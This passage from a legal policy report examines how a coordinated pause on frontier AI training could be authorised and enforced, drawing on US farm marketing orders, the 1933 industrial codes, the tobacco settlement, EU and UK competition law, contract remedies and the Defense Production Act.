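Besides limiting sales, the federal raisin order in some years made growers give part of their crop to a committee made up largely of growers and others in the raisin business. The committee demanded 47% of the crop in 2002–03 and 30% in 2003–04, and it sold those raisins outside the ordinary market or gave them away. Growers were entitled to any money left after expenses and export subsidies, but in one of those years nothing was left.

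Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins, refused to hand any over. The government sent trucks, and the Hornes turned them away. The government then demanded about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It held that the government had to pay for the raisins because the Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property without just compensation. The Court acknowledged that a production limit might cost a grower just as much, but said the Constitution treats a limit differently from a physical seizure.

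A compulsory pause would probably count as a limit on the use of property, since developers would keep their computers and models. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer could still argue that a pause went "too far", which courts judge by considering the owner's losses and reasonable expectations. The government would face a harder case if it made developers hand over model weights or a share of their computing capacity without payment.

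Demands for safety information seem less risky. The Court had earlier allowed regulators to require safety data from pesticide makers in return for a licence to sell. The government cited that case against the Hornes, and the Court replied that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." An AI regulator would try to show that AI resembles pesticides. Developers would answer that running their own computers is an ordinary use of property, not a government benefit.

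### Peanuts and pig serum

Two lesser-known farm laws come closer to an agreement among AI developers, because they cover safety and manufacturing.

Peanut handlers had a marketing agreement that required inspections, partly to detect aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces. In 1989 Congress applied the agreement's inspection and quality rules to handlers who had not signed. Only peanuts that met the agreement's standards could be sold for human consumption, and non-signers had to pay most of the same fees. Congress did not require a vote. It tied the penalty for violations to a government support price, and in 1996 it repealed the section that set that price.

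The second law, from 1935, covers the serum and virus that farmers used to immunise pigs against hog cholera. The law is still in the U.S. Code, although the United States declared itself free of the disease in 1978. The Secretary can make an antitrust-exempt agreement with manufacturers, which may require each to hold a reserve of at least 40% of its previous year's sales. Once firms handling 75% of the volume have signed, the Secretary "shall issue an order" that imposes the same terms on all the others. The order ends when the agreement ends.

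This law's threshold gives large firms a veto. Suppose four AI developers account for 30%, 25%, 15% and 10% of all large-scale training, and smaller ones for the remaining 20%. The four together have 80%, enough to bind everyone else. If the largest stays out, the others can reach at most 70%, and nobody outside the agreement has to stop. Any firm with more than a quarter of the total could block the pause this way. The marketing-order law avoids the problem by letting the Secretary act without the handlers' signatures.

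### The codes of 1933

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 applied the idea to almost the whole economy. Congress hoped to end the Depression by stopping firms from cutting prices and wages to survive. A trade association would write a "code of fair competition" for its industry, and the President could approve it, change it or impose one himself. To approve an association's code, he had to find that the association was "truly representative" and that the code did not promote monopoly.

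Once the President approved a code under the National Industrial Recovery Act, it bound every firm in the industry. Violating a code was a crime, with fines of up to $500 a day. Section 5, reprinted in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *New Deal Legislation*, exempted the codes and any action that complied with them from antitrust law. According to a collection of recovery documents from the International Labour Office, the President could also license businesses, withdraw the licence of one that competed unfairly, and restrict imports that endangered a code.

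The government approved more than 500 codes in under two years. The first, for cotton textiles, barred mills from running their machines for more than two 40-hour shifts a week but did not limit how much cloth they could sell. A cap on training compute would be a similar restriction. Mills soon wanted exceptions, and the National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* records that officials refused the industry a "further exemption" from the machine-hours rule for tire yarns and fabrics. AI developers under a cap would probably make similar requests for medical or military models.

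Many firms ignored the codes. The government relied at first on publicity, giving firms that complied a Blue Eagle emblem and urging consumers to shop only where they saw it. It prosecuted few violators, partly because it doubted that the law would survive in court. The economist Barbara Alexander argued in 1997 that the codes broke down most in industries where firms had very different costs, since low-cost firms gained little from high prices and had more reason to cheat. AI developers also differ widely in their costs and prospects, so a pause that suited the leaders might not suit a rival about to catch up.

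Small businesses complained that large ones wrote the codes, and in 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that many codes favoured the biggest firms.

The codes' economic effects are hard to isolate because the government changed so much else in 1933, including the gold value of the dollar. Industrial output rose by more than half between March and July, before most codes took effect, and then fell back in the autumn. Some of the rise probably came from firms building up stocks before the codes raised their costs.

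Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004) that policies letting firms fix prices in return for paying higher wages prolonged the Depression. They estimated that these policies, which they argue continued in other forms after 1935, explain about 60% of the gap between actual output and its long-run trend. Gauti Eggertsson reached the opposite conclusion in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012), arguing that higher expected prices encouraged spending when interest rates were close to zero. They disagree about output, but all three assume that the policies raised prices. A pause would not bring the benefit Eggertsson describes, because the economy would not be in a depression.

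### Why the codes were unconstitutional

The Schechter family ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. Their industry's code set a 40-hour week and a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour, and it required retailers to buy chickens by the coop or half coop without choosing individual birds. The associations behind the code represented about 90% of the local trade. A jury convicted the Schechters on 18 counts of breaking the code, 10 of them for letting customers pick their chickens, and on a conspiracy charge.

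The Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), about three weeks before the Act was due to expire. It gave two reasons. The first was that the Schechters' sales were local, so Congress could not regulate them. Later courts have taken a much broader view of interstate commerce, so this part of the ruling would pose little risk to a national law on frontier AI.

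The second reason still matters. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress may leave details to others only if it sets the policy and standards itself. The Recovery Act offered little beyond general aims such as industrial recovery. The Court thought it obvious that Congress could not let trade associations write laws for their own industries. It held that the President's approval did not solve the problem, because his discretion was "virtually unfettered".

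The Court also distinguished the codes from an ordinary exemption, because the Act went beyond giving voluntary groups "privileges or immunities" and created laws "binding equally those who assent and those who do not assent". Congress can therefore exempt a pause agreement from antitrust law without raising the problem that defeated the codes, unless the agreement also binds developers that rejected it.

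Later cases show how large a role industry can have. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court rejected a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. It objected that the law gave power over some firms to their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a new coal law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a telephone subsidy programme that relies on financial estimates from a private company, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

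Votes are also acceptable if they decide only whether a rule takes effect. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a law that let tobacco growers vote on whether federal inspection would apply to their market, because Congress had written the rule and made it conditional on their consent.

The pig serum law falls between these cases. The Secretary must extend the manufacturers' terms to everyone, which resembles *Carter Coal*. But he is a party to the agreement, holds a hearing first and can include only terms that he finds will serve the law's purpose, so he has effectively approved the terms by the time he signs. A law for AI would be safer if it allowed rather than required the official to extend the agreement, and only after considering the outsiders' objections.

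### The tobacco settlement

In November 1998, 46 states and the four largest cigarette makers, which sold about 97% of the country's cigarettes, settled lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The companies accepted limits on advertising and promised the states about $206 billion over 25 years. They had agreed to a broader deal in 1997 that would have needed Congress to grant an antitrust exemption, but the Senate abandoned its tobacco bill in June 1998. The November settlement went ahead without an exemption.

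The annual payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, so they work much like a tax. A small maker that had not signed could avoid this cost and undercut the four that had. To prevent this, the settlement let small companies that joined early pay nothing on sales up to about their existing market share, and dozens of small companies eventually joined. The states also passed escrow laws to put pressure on companies that stayed out.

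An escrow law makes each outsider deposit money for every cigarette it sells in the state, as security against future lawsuits. The rate began at about 19 cents a pack for 1999 and rose in stages to about 38 cents from 2007, before adjustment for inflation. The company keeps the interest, and after 25 years it gets back whatever the state has not won from it. A company that knowingly fails to pay can owe a penalty of up to three times the missing deposit, and after a second knowing violation a court can ban it from selling in the state for up to two years.

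States had good reason to enforce these laws. If the signatories lost enough market share because of the settlement, they could pay less to any state that had not passed an escrow law and enforced it diligently. In 2013 arbitrators decided that six states had not enforced theirs diligently in 2003.

The first version of the law had a serious loophole because it refunded any deposit above the state's share of what the company would have paid as a signatory. A company that sold all its cigarettes in a state entitled to 2% of the national payments could therefore recover about 98% of its deposit. The market share of companies that had not signed grew from under 1% in 1997 to roughly 8% in 2003. States then closed the loophole, and many barred shops from selling any brand missing from an official list of compliant makers.

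The major companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement. The increase was more than twice the initial escrow rate, so a company that had not signed could pay its deposits in full and still undercut them. Smokers bore most of the cost of the settlement, which the states presented as a punishment of the companies.

### The antitrust challenges

Wholesalers and small importers sued, claiming that the settlement had created a state-protected cartel. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that they had described an antitrust violation. It also thought that the states had not supervised cigarette prices closely enough for the state-action doctrine to apply. The companies still won because the court treated their negotiations with the states as petitioning the government.

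A different appeals court let importers proceed with a challenge to New York's escrow law in *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004). The importers lost at trial, and the court upheld that result in 2010. Other appeals courts have also rejected such challenges, generally reasoning that the laws let each manufacturer set its own prices and did not require anyone to join a cartel.

AI companies could rely on *Bedell* only if state attorneys general sued them, perhaps over an attack by their AI agents, and then negotiated a pause as part of the settlement. The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 are private plaintiffs, so talks with them would not be petitioning in the same sense. A pause would also limit output directly, whereas the tobacco settlement left each company free to sell as many cigarettes as it could.

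### A statute for AI developers

| Precedent | How it reached outsiders | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing orders | A regulation on the agreement's terms, after a growers' vote | Seizing property requires payment, and the fines are small |
| Peanut law | Congress applied the agreement's safety rules to non-signers | The penalty depended on another programme |
| Pig serum law | A mandatory order once 75% of the industry had signed | Large firms have a veto, and competitors largely write the rule |
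| Codes of 1933 | Criminal penalties under a code that the President had approved | Congress set no real standards |
| Escrow laws | Compulsory deposits from firms that did not join | Firms can pay and carry on |

Escrow would be the easiest device to copy, since states could pass such laws without Congress. But it would do little to stop a rich company from training. If a developer could earn 15% a year on its money and the escrow account paid 4%, each $1 billion on deposit would cost it about $110 million a year. If staying out of the pause were worth $5 billion a year, the state would have to require a deposit of more than $45 billion to make joining more profitable. A deposit linked to sales would also miss models that a developer uses only internally.

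A better model would combine the marketing order with the threshold in the pig serum law. Congress would need to pass a statute that did the following:

1. Named the dangers that justify a pause and the kind of test that shows them, so that the official applies a standard set by Congress.
2. Let a federal official sign an antitrust-exempt pause agreement with developers after a public hearing.
3. Allowed the official to extend the agreement to all developers above a certain size, once signatories accounted for a stated share of large-scale training. The official would need an override, like the one for marketing orders, in case the largest developer refused to sign.
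4. Covered training and internal use as well as sales.
5. Tied penalties to the cost of the forbidden training run, much as the government charged the Hornes the value of their raisins.
6. Ended the order when the agreement expired or the official found that the danger had passed.

Farm orders also require the consent of the growers they are meant to help. A pause is meant to protect the public, which has no comparable vote, so the hearing and the official's reasons would have to carry more weight.

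Congress could instead order every developer to pause when its model fails a test. This would be simpler, and developers would not need an antitrust exemption. Starting from an agreement would have the advantage of letting developers work out the technical terms and try them on themselves before the government imposed them on anyone else. But a bill that extended the agreement to outsiders would need nearly as much political support as a direct order.

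## A pause under European competition law

An antitrust exemption from Congress would not cover European competition law, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their models in Europe. The main European Union rule is Article 101 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it alongside member states' competition authorities and courts.

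### What Article 101 forbids

Article 101(1) bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint cap on AI training would limit technical development almost by definition.

A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that the authority does not have to show what it did to the market. This resembles the American per se rule, except that companies may still try to justify the agreement under Article 101(3). They must prove that it meets four conditions:

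1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to the benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

An agreement that breaches EU competition law is void, and injured customers can claim their actual loss but not triple damages. The Commission can also fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Under its 2006 guidelines, the fine for limiting output is up to 30% of the company's yearly European sales of the product for each year the agreement lasted, plus a one-off charge of 15–25% of those sales. If a developer with €4 billion of such sales joined a six-month pause and the Commission applied 16% to both parts, the one-off charge would be €640 million and the half-year's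 fine €320 million, for a total of €960 million before any adjustment.

### Companies judge their own agreements

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption. Regulation 1/2003 ended that system. Companies now decide for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions. They find out whether they were right only if an authority or a court examines it.

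The Commission can still give informal guidance by letter on a novel question. In April 2020 it sent such a letter to a trade association of medicine makers that wanted to cooperate against pandemic shortages, and in 2025 it sent one to port operators that planned to buy electric equipment together. Like an American business review letter, a guidance letter does not bind courts.

The Commission can also issue a formal decision that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it. Such a decision would protect companies much better, because national authorities and courts may not contradict it. But companies have no right to request one, and the Commission appears never to have issued one.

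In 2020 the Commission used a crisis clause in EU farm law to let producers of milk, potatoes and flowers plan their output jointly for up to six months. No comparable clause exists for software, so EU legislators would have to create one.

### Irish beef

In 2002 Ireland's ten main beef processors set up a society to deal with overcapacity. They planned to cut capacity by about 25%. Some processors would close their plants and promise to stay out of Irish beef processing for two years. The remaining companies would compensate them by paying the society €2 for each animal within their usual volume and €11 for each one above it.

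The Irish competition authority sued, and in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society* (2008) the EU's Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object. The processors had argued that they wanted to rescue a struggling industry, not exploit customers, but the Court held that an agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also pursues a legitimate aim, and that such aims matter only under Article 101(3). The case went back to Ireland for a ruling on that article's four conditions, but the society gave up its claim for exemption in 2011.

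AI developers would therefore gain little by arguing safety at the first stage. The €11 charge should also worry them, because it made expansion expensive, much as a penalty for training above an agreed cap would. Developers could reply that no one would leave the market during a pause. That argument helps the case for a short pause, but the ban on limiting technical development contains no exception for temporary limits.

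### Car emissions

The closest European case to a pause concerned diesel exhaust. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 while developing systems that inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. According to the Commission, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each company learned from this that its rivals would not clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although all had the technology.

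In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without price fixing or market sharing, and it cut the fines by 20% for that reason. AI developers could not expect the same discount, because their case would no longer be the first of its kind.

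The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were lawful. They could standardise the tank's filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop dosing software together. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a common format for incident reports, a shared test suite or jointly written monitoring software, but they could not tell one another how capable their next models would be without legal risk.

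Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which kept cars dirtier than they could have been, a pause is meant to make AI safer. Under the Irish beef judgment, this difference matters mainly to whether a pause meets the four conditions for exemption in Article 101(3).

### The four conditions applied to a pause

A pause agreement could require developers to hold back models shown to be able to attack computer networks unaided, until an independent tester accepts the safeguards or 90 days pass. It could instead require them to stop all large training runs for a year.

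Safety can count as a benefit under European law, because a safer model is a better product. European law is therefore more receptive to safety arguments than the US rule of reason, under which the Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition. But the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors require benefits to be specific and verifiable. Developers could show that a model broke into test networks before a repair and could not afterwards. To justify a year's halt, however, they would have to estimate how much it reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

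The second condition is harder because the benefits of a pause mostly go to people who are not customers. The Commission was more generous in 1999, when it exempted washing-machine makers that had agreed to stop selling their least efficient models. It found that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, although buyers would also save on electricity. Under the stricter 2023 guidelines, benefits to the public count only if the public largely overlaps with the customers in the affected market, and only the customers' share can offset their losses.

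Suppose a pause costs European subscribers €2 billion in delayed improvements but lowers by one percentage point the chance of a cyberattack that would cost Europe €500 billion. The expected benefit is €5 billion. If subscribers would suffer 30% of the damage, their share of the benefit is €1.5 billion, which is less than they lose, so the pause fails. If they would suffer 60%, their share is €3 billion and it passes. The companies' case therefore gets stronger as more Europeans use AI.

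The guidelines accept that cooperation may be indispensable when a first mover would bear costs on which its rivals could free-ride, which is close to the prisoner's dilemma argument. An agreement is usually not indispensable, however, if the law already requires what the companies have agreed to do. The EU's AI Act obliges makers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks, but it generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a release, according to *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners. An agreement on training could therefore fill a gap. The year-long halt would still probably not count as indispensable, because developers would have to explain why they could not use tests to decide which runs to stop.

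The last condition looks like a serious problem, since the signatories might include nearly every leading developer. But the washing-machine makers met it with more than 90% of their market, and the guidelines allow a temporary loss of competition if it can resume undamaged. Both designs would leave companies free to compete on price and on existing models. The 90-day hold is more likely to leave competition undamaged, because a developer that skipped a year of training might not catch up with Chinese rivals. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they do not impede entry or expansion.

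The guidelines also offer a safe harbour for sustainability standards. Participation must be open and voluntary, and each company must remain free to exceed the standard. Companies may exchange only the sensitive information they need, and outsiders must have access to the result. The standard must also either cover no more than 20% of the market or avoid a significant rise in price or fall in quality. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, though they do not list AI safety. A common test for dangerous abilities could meet these terms, but a pause would not, because it withholds better products and would be pointless if it covered only 20% of the market.

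### Rules that serve a public interest

Under a separate line of cases, some restrictive rules fall outside Article 101(1), so they don't have to meet the four conditions for an exemption. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2006, the Court applied similar reasoning to anti-doping rules in swimming.

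Safety arguments have been less successful. In 2014 the Court considered Italian minimum charges for road haulage, which the state defended as a way to keep tired drivers and badly maintained lorries off the road. The Court accepted road safety as a legitimate aim but found that the charges went further than necessary, because rules on working hours and vehicle checks served that aim more directly.

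In three sports judgments of December 2023, including *European Superleague Company*, the Court confined the *Wouters* exception to agreements that restrict competition only by effect. Agreements that restrict competition by object must instead satisfy Article 101(3). The exception might therefore protect an independent body's safety rules, but it would probably not protect an agreement to halt training.

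### What American approval is worth

In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American producers defended a price cartel by pointing out that a US statute, the Webb–Pomerene Act of 1918, exempted export associations from antitrust law. The Court of Justice rejected the argument because the Act "merely exempts" such cartels and does not require companies to form them, so the producers could have obeyed both legal systems by not forming one. The Court later struck down most of the Commission's findings for lack of proof, but it did not overturn this ruling.

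A pause under section 708 or the CATS Act would be in the same position. American law would allow the developers to pause together but leave them free to decide separately, as European law requires. Signing in Washington would not avoid Article 101, which covers foreign agreements that companies carry out in the EU or that have immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects there.

Shipping offers a precedent for an agreement to limit capacity. Under the Trans-Atlantic Agreement, the main North Atlantic lines agreed to leave part of their ships' capacity unused. Filing the agreement with the US Federal Maritime Commission in 1992 exempted it from US antitrust law, but the European Commission prohibited it in 1994, and an EU court upheld most of that decision in 2002.

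In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) the Court held that Article 101 does not apply where national law requires anticompetitive conduct or leaves companies no room to compete, but that companies remain liable if the law only encourages such conduct. The case concerned a member state's law, and the Court has not clearly settled whether an order from a foreign government has the same effect. The Commission considered this defence in its air cargo cartel case, but found that foreign aviation rules had not forced the airlines to coordinate surcharges. An American law ordering developers to stop training would give the companies subject to it a much better defence than government approval would, but a French developer that joined the pause by choice could not rely on it.

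EU law can also compel some of the steps a pause would require. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a risky model in Europe, and fine it for refusing. Companies that obeyed such an order would not be colluding. This power covers only models on the market, so it would not reach secret training runs.

Companies that share more information than the law requires risk infringing Article 101. Portuguese banks accused of exchanging information on prices and costs argued that consumer law already required them to disclose it. In *Banco BPN* the Court of Justice accepted that a legally required exchange does not infringe Article 101 if it affects the market no more than compliance would. European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* explains that the Portuguese court then found that the banks had shared more than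 the law required. Developers who added their training schedules to mandatory safety reports would run the same risk.

American approval might still help in practice. The Attorney General's finding that no milder agreement would work could help the companies argue that the pause is indispensable, and the Commission can take American interests into account when deciding whether to open a case. Private plaintiffs and national courts have no reason to hold back for the sake of those interests.

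### The United Kingdom

The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar ban and largely the same four conditions. British courts generally follow EU judgments from before 2021, so Irish beef and *Wood Pulp* are still relevant. The British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has also punished companies for limiting green competition. In 2025 it fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies almost £78 million for agreements on recycling old vehicles, including an agreement not to advertise that a car was more recyclable than the law required.

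Two features of the British system are more promising for a pause. The first is the CMA's 2023 guidance on green agreements, which lets companies count the benefits to all UK consumers of fighting climate change, not just the benefits to their own customers. If the CMA treated catastrophic AI risk the same way, the pause in the example above would pass whatever share of the damage fell on subscribers, provided the €5 billion benefit went to UK consumers.

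The other is the Secretary of State's power to exclude an agreement from the ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers used it in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. An order could protect a pause in Britain within weeks, without the presidential initiative and supervised drafting that section 708 requires. Like the American instruments, it would permit the pause but not compel it.

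### What European officials said in 2026

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed an AI slowdown on 16 September and promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (Reuters, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026). She also committed the EU to work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating and verifying advanced models (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026). That work could help to verify a pause, but the speech, as reported, offered the laboratories no protection from competition law.

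Competition officials sounded more cautious. Two days earlier, Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, had called the companies' warnings "absolutely worrying", according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE*. She wanted AI governance to rest on competitive markets that avoid concentrated power. The day after von der Leyen's speech, Europe's antitrust chief said competition reduces the risks of AI, according to the headline of Perlman (2026), *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. On that view, a pause would remove one of the safeguards.

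Asked about Anthropic's proposal, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said he knew of no contact with the company and stressed that obeying EU rules was not optional (Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*).

Von der Leyen's invitation would make it awkward for the Commission to fine companies for acting on it. But the invitation would not bind national authorities or courts, and under *Ladbroke* official encouragement is no defence. Developers who accept should therefore ask for a guidance letter before they discuss timetables with one another. In Britain, the CMA appears to have taken no public position on a coordinated slowdown.

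## Holding a signatory to the pause

Suppose developers A and B sign a government-approved agreement not to start any training run above a fixed amount of computing power between January and June. In March, B secretly starts one. Section 708, the CATS Act and European guidance letters give no official the power to fine B for this. If the two companies signed a contract, A could sue B for breach.

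### Whether a court will enforce the promise

Without an exemption, A would probably lose. *Continental Wall Paper v. Voight* (1909) involved a cartel of more than thirty firms that sold over 98% of the wallpaper in the United States. A wholesaler had refused to pay the cartel's selling company $56,762.10 for goods it had received. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the wholesaler did not have to pay, because a judgment for the company would have helped the cartel profit from its illegal agreements. Justice Holmes dissented, arguing that these were ordinary sales and the buyer owed the price.

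The U.S. Supreme Court later narrowed the rule, but not in a way that would help A. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), an onion grower agreed to buy 50 carloads of onions at $960 each. Both sides also promised not to deliver onions on the futures exchange for the rest of the season, to keep the price up. When the grower stopped paying, the Court made him pay, because a completed sale at a fair price made sense by itself. But it also said that no court could enforce the promise not to deliver if that promise broke the Sherman Act. A promise not to train is like the promise not to deliver. If A had also rented computing time from B, it would still owe the rent, but neither could hold the other to the pause.

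*McMullen v. Hoffman* (1899) is closer to a dispute between signatories. Two contractors secretly agreed to share the profit from a contract, then submitted separate bids of $465,722 and $514,664 as if they were competing. The lower bid won, and the losing bidder sued for his share. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement.

The companies could not solve the problem by agreeing on a payment for breach. In *Kaiser Steel Corp. v. Mullins* (1982), a steel company had promised to pay into union funds whenever it bought coal from producers that did not contribute to them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that if the promise was illegal, a court order to pay would require unlawful conduct.

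An exemption helps enforcement mainly by removing this obstacle, though perhaps not completely, because the exemptions available to AI developers are defences that someone has to prove. If A sued B and relied on the CATS Act, B could reply that the pause was illegal, and A might have to prove that it had paused in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed risk. B could therefore try to escape its promise by attacking A's motives. Approval under section 708 would put A in a better position, since officials would already have found the agreement necessary.

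### What A could win

A court enforcing a contract normally awards the injured party enough money to put it where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A would have to prove its loss with reasonable certainty. If B uses its secret model only inside the company, A may not have lost a single customer yet. The greater danger to the public would not count, because A can claim only its own loss.

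Even if A can prove its loss, that loss may be smaller than B's gain. Suppose the secret run earns B $2 billion, including $500 million from customers who would have stayed with A. If A wins the full $500 million in damages, B still keeps $1.5 billion.

The contract could instead fix the damages in advance. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. A sum large enough to deter B may count as a penalty, because it has to exceed B's gain from a breach and allow for the chance that nobody finds out. English courts have been more tolerant since 2015, accepting a clause that protects a legitimate interest unless the sum is out of all proportion to that interest. The companies could choose English law for their contract, but B could then argue that the pause broke British competition law.

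A's most useful remedy is probably a court order that stops the run. Courts have long been more willing to forbid an act than to compel one. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English judge would not force an opera singer to perform for the theatre manager who had hired her, but he forbade her to sing for his rival. A promise not to train fits this pattern well. In the United States, A would have to show that money could not repair the harm and that an order would not damage the public interest. B would argue that the order held back useful technology. The Attorney General's finding under section 708 would help A answer that argument, but a CATS Act notice would not, because no official has to assess it.

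### Leaving instead of cheating

B might not need to break the agreement. Under section 708, it could write to the sponsor in March, withdraw, and then train openly. The one advantage to B of training in secret would be that A would go on pausing.

An enforceable pause therefore needs a notice period long enough for the others to respond. If a large run takes three months to prepare, 30 days' notice gives them little time, since B can do most of the preparation before giving notice. The sponsor could write its own rules with a longer period, or ask each developer to sign a separate contract with the government, as tanker owners did in the 1950s. The government itself could then sue B without having to show lost customers.

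Section 708 does contain one penalty of its own. Its defence protects only a company that "acted in accordance with the terms" (U.S. Code, *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*). B might therefore lose its protection even for January and February, when it did pause, and face a claim for triple damages from its subscribers. No court has decided this, and the damages for a two-month pause would probably be small.

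### Retaliation

A can also respond without a court by starting to train again. The payoff table at the start of the report shows when this threat would be enough to deter B from cheating. Suppose its numbers are monthly earnings and the pause lasts six months. A company that keeps the agreement earns 3 a month, or 18 in total. If B cheats from the first day, it earns 4 a month until A finds out, and 2 a month afterwards because both are racing.

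| A finds out after | B earns |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 + (5 × 2) = 14 |
| 3 months | (3 × 4) + (3 × 2) = 18 |
| 5 months | (5 × 4) + 2 = 22 |
| Never | 6 × 4 = 24 |

B gains by cheating from the start only if it can hide the cheating for more than three months. But in June, the last month, B always gains by cheating, because it earns 4 instead of 3 and A has no time left to retaliate. If both companies see this, neither expects the other to keep the agreement in June, so the threat of retaliation in June no longer deters cheating in May. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to January. The problem is smaller when nobody knows exactly when the pause will end, as with a pause that lasts until an evaluator accepts a repair. A fixed end date makes a pause easier to defend under antitrust law, but it makes retaliation less effective.

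Retaliation also ends the pause. The threat of it may discourage B from cheating, but if B cheats anyway, the public gets the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Orders, public promises and statutes

If the agreement were filed with a regulator, as under the Shipping Act, the regulator could fine B for each day it departed from the filed terms, whether or not A complained. Three other instruments could also involve a public authority.

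**A consent decree** is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. If federal or state officials sued developers over attacks by their AI agents, each developer might settle by accepting limits on training. Each would settle with the government, so the developers would not necessarily have to promise one another anything. B could not leave without the judge's permission, and if it broke the decree, the judge could fine it every day until it stopped. Punishing B for a training run it had already finished would be harder. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court held that $52 million in contempt fines against a union amounted to criminal punishment, so the union had a right to a jury trial. A decree must also stay within the subject of the lawsuit, so a case about hacking would not easily support a general halt to research.

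**A deception case** would rest on what B told the public. If B announced a pause and then trained in secret, the FTC could argue that B had misled consumers. The FTC would have to show that the claim affected their choices, and B might reply that subscribers care about the quality of the model, not whether the company has paused. A first case usually ends in an order to stop the deception, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the FTC to win refunds. Breaking such an order costs far more. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated an earlier FTC privacy order. Investors could also sue a listed company for false statements if its shares fell when the truth came out.

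One advantage of a deception case over the other instruments is that a developer can make a public promise without any agreement with its rivals. But the law requires B only to be honest, so B could announce in March that it was resuming training without deceiving anyone.

Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer wrote a pause into its plan, the state attorney general could enforce it. But the developer could later remove the pause, provided it published the change and its reasons.

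**A statute** could impose the duty to pause directly, give inspectors access, and close off ways of leaving the pause. It would also avoid disputes over whether a large agreed sum is a penalty, since legislatures may set penalties that private parties may not. Congress has not passed such a law, so supporters of a pause have looked for compulsory powers the government already has.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

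The best-known of these powers is in Title I of the Defense Production Act, which is separate from the voluntary agreements in section 708. Rozenshtein explains that Title I lets the President make companies fill defence orders first, a well-established power that would not stop anyone from training. The President can also make companies accept contracts, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks national defence requires.

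A President who wanted to stop B might use the allocation power to reserve its data centres for defensive work and forbid large training runs there. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper, which limited how much some civilian manufacturers could make. But presidents have barely used the power since, and courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim vast authority based on unclear wording. The Act also requires extra findings before the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in March would limit such control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

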